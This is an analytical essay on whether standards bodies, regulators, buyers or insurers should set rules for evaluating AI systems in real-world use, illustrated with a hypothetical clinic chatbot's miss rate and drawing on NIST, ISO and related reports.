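A standards committee could write the clinics' clause and an auditor could check it, but the committee may not be the right group to write it, and now may not be the right time to start. Even some of the people who most want evidence from deployment are not asking for a standard.

### The case for shared rules

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for a new approach. Like CIRCLE, it separates a system's immediate outputs from its later effects on people and society. Benchmarks measure only the outputs, but most people deciding whether to buy a system are asking about later effects, such as whether an assistant will save a council's clerks time.

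According to Schwartz and colleagues, nobody has built the infrastructure to answer such questions. They propose testing hubs where organisations would bring their questions. Members of the public would help describe the context and take part in the tests, and independent testers would add credibility. Field tests would last days or weeks, so evaluators could see how people adapt to a system.

The argument so far supports more field tests, but not necessarily standards. The case for standards is that if hubs define their measures differently, buyers won't be able to compare their figures, and shared rules would fix this. That case is reasonable, but *Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no trial of a hub.

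*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes an attempt to build the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University. In its testing sandbox, thousands of remote participants would work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report whether they used the output, reworked it or gave up. Software would run the same scenarios as scripted chats. People and a language model would then score both sets of results using the same scoring guides, and any gap between the scripted and human results would show how much the results depend on the users. A metrics hub would publish measures such as the amount of rework, success rates in different languages and early signs of harm.

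FRAME is still developing both parts. A large remote panel might give the clinics a better field test than they could afford alone, but it wouldn't reveal that nobody answers the nurse button after 8 pm. Reva Schwartz is the first author of both papers, the plan for NIST's ARIA pilot and CIRCLE, so these four documents supporting the approach are closer to one research programme than to four separate endorsements.

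Support from business is therefore more informative. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, told NIST that its testing framework should support continuous monitoring after deployment to detect unexpected behaviour and new threats. It also asked for a common severity scale and sector-specific examples. However, the Chamber wants standards to stay voluntary, and a framework could support monitoring by only recommending it. The letter shows that monitoring is uncontroversial in principle, but gives little indication of whether the Chamber's members would accept a standard that requires it.

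Practitioners also want guidance. The questions they raised at NIST's monitoring workshops come up in every deployment, and a committee could answer many of them once for everyone. Dunietz reports in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people who work with NIST on standards have repeatedly asked for some standards as soon as possible and for a very wide range of people to help write them, though it is hard to do both.

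### NIST's framework

In its 2025 outline for a testing standard, NIST agrees with critics about much of the problem. It says that a system that seems to work well in one evaluation may perform differently where people or organisations interact with it differently. It also warns that evaluation results go out of date, especially for AI. Yet it concludes that the field is moving too fast for a specific or technical standard.

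Instead, NIST proposes a framework. The main text would define the concepts and help an organisation turn its objectives into requirements and then choose methods. One appendix would give worked examples, and another would summarise current methods. This is defensible, because a standard that named the best method of 2025 and took three years to publish might require something that evaluators had already abandoned. A standard made up only of tests would also leave out worthwhile questions that nobody can test.

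The drawback is that a framework requires little of anyone. The clinics could probably follow it and write down sensible objectives without ever reading a transcript.

The framework is also some way off. NIST announced its Zero Drafts project in March 2025 and chose two topics for the pilot. The first, on public documentation of models and datasets, reached a full public draft in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. The second, on testing, was still an outline then, although comments on the outline had been due in September 2025. Even if NIST finishes the testing draft in early 2027, and both INCITS/AI and SC 42 take it up, the usual three years would put publication at around 2030. A thorough draft might shorten this, as the project intends. Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, treats whether the process will make standards faster and broader as an open question.

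### Immature methods

One argument for waiting is that the evaluation methods are still unproven. Nobody has reported a trial of CIRCLE, the ARIA pilot's scores came without margins of error, and automated reviewers did little better than chance at spotting incomplete medical answers. A standard that required any of these methods would give it official backing, and organisations would go on using it because auditors ask for it.

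But the methods in the clinics' clause are old. Random samples, two independent readers and an alarm level fixed in advance don't depend on any discovery about AI. A committee could require these methods now and leave harder constructs such as over-reliance, which lack settled measures, to guidance.

The claim that the science is immature also has political uses. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, quote Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the science of testing AI systems is much less developed than the science of testing aircraft and cars. They read the testimony as an argument for delaying regulation and funding research instead. Amodei also said that it is hard to understand an AI system's bad behaviour fully without deploying it widely. If he is right, it makes little sense to wait for the science to mature before measuring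 systems in use, because much of the evidence needed to develop it comes from use.

### Repeatability

A second evaluator can't reproduce the clinics' result the way a laboratory can repeat a benchmark, because nobody can repeat the events of March with the same patients. A certificate based on such a result might seem worthless.

However, measurement standards do not require two results to be identical. ISO 5725, on the accuracy of measurement methods, uses a *reproducibility limit*. Two laboratories' results are expected to differ by no more than this limit 95% of the time. The clinics can calculate something similar. Suppose the chatbot missed 5% of the month's 1,000 urgent cases, and two teams each draw 200 of those cases at random. Chance alone would seldom make their counts differ by more than about eight misses. Counts of 7 and 13 are therefore compatible, but if the counts were 4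 and 16, someone should check whether the teams applied different rules.

This works because the transcripts still exist, but not for a session with volunteers, who would remember the case the second time. Schwartz and Waters would reuse scenarios with new participants, which makes results more repeatable but keeps the test further from ordinary use. It also doesn't help the clinics compare months, for which they still need a comparison group.

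### Differences between settings

A single standard for schools and hospitals might be useless because they have so little in common. Laws also differ between countries. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as a case study. One expert said it would be illegal in the UK to deploy a standard based on the American four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as possible evidence of discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate.

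The sepsis model needed very different alert scores at Michigan and Emory. Fixing one score for every hospital would have failed at most of them, but a standard procedure for finding each hospital's own score would have worked at both. This suggests that differences between sites are a reason to standardise the procedure and let users use it to set their own scores.

Some uses still need their own rules, such as a list of urgent symptoms, and these rules could multiply. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analysed 517 entries in a public database of AI standards. There are fewer than 517 distinct standards, because the database lists some versions separately. Even so, Schiff expects organisations to struggle to tell which standards are relevant or of good quality.

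Having many standards isn't always a problem. Schiff cites a study that found more than 250 technical standards in one laptop, and people use laptops without reading any of them. Engineers usually notice when two hardware standards conflict because something fails to connect, but if two standards define a missed urgent case differently, the clinics may never find out. A committee should therefore write separate rules only for uses where errors do serious harm, and refer to one common method in all of them.

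### Costs

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many people see work on context as slow and expensive compared with benchmarks. Much of the cost is fixed, so small suppliers pay more per customer. A $100,000 evaluation costs a supplier with 200 customers $500 per customer, and a supplier with five customers $20,000 per customer. Abdu and Jacobs add that powerful companies may push for complex standards to keep competitors out.

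The absence of a standard can also favour large firms. If each of the small supplier's five customers demands its own $30,000 test, the tests cost $150,000 in total. A single evaluation that all five accept would be cheaper, and shared facilities would reduce the cost further. Under FRAME's plan, organisations that sponsor evaluations would support the sandbox, and others could use the results without building a sandbox themselves. But sponsors would also help design the scenarios, so a clinic network that can't afford to sponsor an evaluation may find that nobody has tested patient advice.

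The cost objection is a good argument against holding every system to the same demanding standard, but a weaker one against requirements that get stricter as the stakes rise and let small organisations pool their samples.

### Judgements of value

In the clinics' clause, "fewer than 20 of the 200" means that almost one urgent patient in ten may get bad advice before anyone has to restrict the chatbot. Statistical expertise doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

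Many of the experts who spoke to Roberts and Ziosi doubted that standards bodies are equipped for such questions, because committees have to argue on technical grounds. As a result, committees avoid the subject. An ISO/IEC report on bias, for example, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness. Schiff describes the alternatives as guidance too vague to apply or a checklist that leaves out the context. Schiff suggests a middle way, in which standards set numbers where these suit the subject, such as limits on carbon emissions, and elsewhere prescribe the steps of an assessment but leave room for judgement.

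If a standard leaves out values, the supplier will usually choose them. A committee could write the method and let a health authority set the limit. This division is sensible but incomplete. The rule for calling a case urgent could triple the chatbot's miss rate, so whoever writes that rule partly decides what is acceptable. The people who bear the consequences should help write it.

### Who sits on the committee

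Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that civil society groups, small firms and countries in the Global South are all underrepresented in standards development, mainly because taking part requires too much time and money. One said that large technology companies pay experts to work on standards for 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, but a multinational company can place experts on several national committees and influence several votes.

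Some organizations stay away for reasons other than money. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent because they have no tradition of taking part and can publish guidance faster elsewhere. A standard for the clinics' chatbot might therefore be written without the nurses who use the chatbot or the company that makes its model.

Wider participation can also cause problems, because people who could attend only now and then reopened points on which others had nearly agreed. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants and better training, which seem more useful than another invitation to comment. NIST's free drafts help people who can't pay for finished standards, and anyone can email comments on the drafts. But some civil society experts told Roberts and Ziosi that anything less than full participation would bring no real influence.

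The interview sample was chosen to be diverse rather than representative, and fairness is one of the most contested subjects a committee could face. Doctors disagree about urgent cases, but less than people disagree about fairness, so the experts' pessimism may not apply fully to the clinics' standard.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" problems, which have well-established answers, and leave detailed technical specifications to faster organisations such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. Abdu and Jacobs give a reason for caution about this division. They say companies describe their own evaluations in the language of standards, and so gain the authority that standards earn through domain expertise and consensus. They want standards to come before evaluations. Their essay analyses how companies and officials talk and doesn't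 measure how often anyone is misled. Still, if an ISO standard simply refers to a consortium's benchmark, the consortium will have made the important choices without patients or nurses taking part.

A standard could set conditions for any outside specification it cites. The consortium writing the specification would have to include people who know the field of use and people the AI system affects, declare its members' financial interests, publish the scoring rule and set an expiry date. These conditions would slow consortia down somewhat, but far less than three years of committee work would.

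### The Seoul Statement

On 2 December 2025, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, issued a joint statement in Seoul. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four commitments: to incorporate socio-technical dimensions in standards, to deepen understanding of how standards and human rights interact, to include more kinds of people, and to work with companies on training and other capacity building.

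The first commitment comes close to the critics' position. Its full text, in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), states that the benefits and impact of AI depend on the context in which it is developed and deployed and on how it interacts with people and organisations. A drafter can cite this statement to answer the claim that such matters fall outside the remit of international standards.

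The statement sets no deadline or budget and names no standard that will change. ITU's account of the summit, from the following month, adds no projects to carry out the commitments. On the day of the launch, the Council of Europe's *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary* (2025) said that the Council was already putting the statement into action through its AI convention and its method for assessing risks to human rights. But the Council had adopted both in 2024, so they can't be results of the statement.

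SC 42 finished the text of its benchmarking report too early for the statement to affect it. A better test of the statement's influence will be whether the standards SC 42 starts from 2026 onwards contain requirements about use.

### Other homes for the task

Standards bodies are not the only candidates.

| Home | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | Can set a limit and order a bad system out of use | Covers one sector, and may lack money for monitoring |
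| Public evaluator | Has technical staff and can publish within months | Sees the model or system, but seldom the clinic that uses it |
| Public procurement | Can demand field data in the next contract | Doesn't bind private buyers, and each agency may ask for something different |
| Insurer | Loses money when systems do harm, and sees claims from many customers | Learns only of harm that leads to a claim |
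| Standards body | Can give all the others one vocabulary and one method | Slow, and can't compel anyone |

A regulator is best placed to set the limit, because it has legal authority and answers to elected politicians. It is less clear that a regulator should also set the evaluation method. The FDA knows hospitals well but has few resources for monitoring devices after release, and a council's letter-drafting assistant may have no regulator that checks its performance.

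Public evaluators, such as AI safety institutes, could develop the harder measures. Roberts and Ziosi describe these institutes as technically strong and quick, but found that they have weak links with standards committees. Two non-governmental groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, do have formal liaisons with SC 42.

A large buyer can sometimes change a whole industry by demanding certification from its suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi think this is less likely with general-purpose AI, because its customers are spread over so many sectors that few have enough influence. Such demands might work better for narrow applications. If a national health service refused to buy patient-advice chatbots without a measured miss rate, most makers would probably measure it.

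Insurers have supported similar work before, when fire insurers paid for much of the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. But unlike a fire, a chatbot's bad advice seldom leads to a claim. Suppose an insurer covers 100 clinic networks, each averaging one serious claim every ten years, and half of them adopt a standard that cuts claims by 50%. The insurer would expect five claims a year from the networks without the standard and two or three from those with it. It would need about nine years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and by then the chatbots would have changed many times.

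Someone could also set up a new body. ISO tried to write the standards for the internet but lost out to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which was newer and more agile. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that a new body would succeed in the same way with AI. Computers can't connect unless their makers agree on a standard, so companies had a strong reason to make the Task Force work. They have less reason to support a new body for AI, because a clinic's chatbot, for example, still runs if nobody measures its miss rate.

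Regulators, buyers and insurers would all find the task easier if they shared a way to count misses. This favours a limited role for standards bodies, which would standardise the context description, the log format, and the rules for drawing samples and reporting results. Most of this is trailing-edge work in Roberts and Ziosi's sense. Regulators and buyers could then set the limits, and public evaluators could develop measures of constructs such as over-reliance until they are ready to standardise.

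### How to tell whether a standard helped

Standards committees tend to count publishing a standard as success. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, finds very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and perhaps none on standards for emerging technologies such as AI. Lane wrote the report under an agreement with NIST, but it doesn't necessarily represent NIST's views.

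Lane begins with a *theory of change*, a written account of how the standard is supposed to produce its benefit. For the clinics, the account might be that networks read samples, find faults, get them fixed and so miss fewer urgent cases. The evaluator then needs a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Nobody can observe that directly, so the evaluator compares networks that adopt the standard with networks that don't. In this invented example, there are 20 of each.

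| | Miss rate a year before | Miss rate a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that adopt | 6% | 4% | −2 points |
| Networks that don't | 8% | 7% | −1 point |

The three-point gap between the groups in the later year overstates the standard's benefit, because well-run networks are more likely to volunteer and the adopters were already better. As in the clinics' staggered rollout, the evaluator should subtract the other group's change from the adopters' change, which leaves one point. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the standard. If the adopters' managers would have improved results faster anyway, even one point is too high.

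Collecting the data would be harder than doing the arithmetic. Networks that ignore the standard don't read transcripts, so they have no miss rate to compare, and the evaluator would have to pay doctors to measure it in every network. Sampling one month in each of the two years, with 200 urgent cases per network, would take about 6,000 hours of doctors' time, and the margin of error would still be at least 1.5 points, too wide to detect a one-point effect. Sampling four months in each year would halve the margin but take about 24,000 hours.

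A lottery would be better where possible. Suppose a health authority offers to help 30 networks adopt the standard, and 60 apply. If it chooses at random who gets help first, the evaluator can compare those 30 networks with the 30 still waiting. Keen managers will then be about equally common in both groups. This comparison measures the effect of offering help, including on networks that never finish adopting the standard, which is what the authority needs to know before it pays for more.

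Lane adds that it is hard to credit any one standard when a chatbot follows several, and that a standard that works in one setting may fail in another. Standards can also do harm, for instance when governments use them to keep out foreign products. The clinics' evaluator should therefore also record false alarms, the doctors' hours and the number of small suppliers that leave the market.

If the benefit is one percentage point, a network with 1,000 urgent cases a month would give ten more patients the right advice. The clause would require 76 hours of reading to achieve this, or almost eight hours of a doctor's time for each of those patients. A health authority could compare this with what the same hours would achieve in a clinic. Nobody can make that comparison for any AI standard today.

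Such studies need not cost much relative to the programmes they assess. Lane cites a US task force that wanted $5 million a year for outside evaluation of a planned national AI research facility, about 1% of the facility's proposed budget. The baseline has to be measured first, because nobody can measure last year's miss rate once the transcripts are gone. A committee that takes three years to write a standard has time to arrange this. ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years to decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it, and the studies' results could inform that decision.
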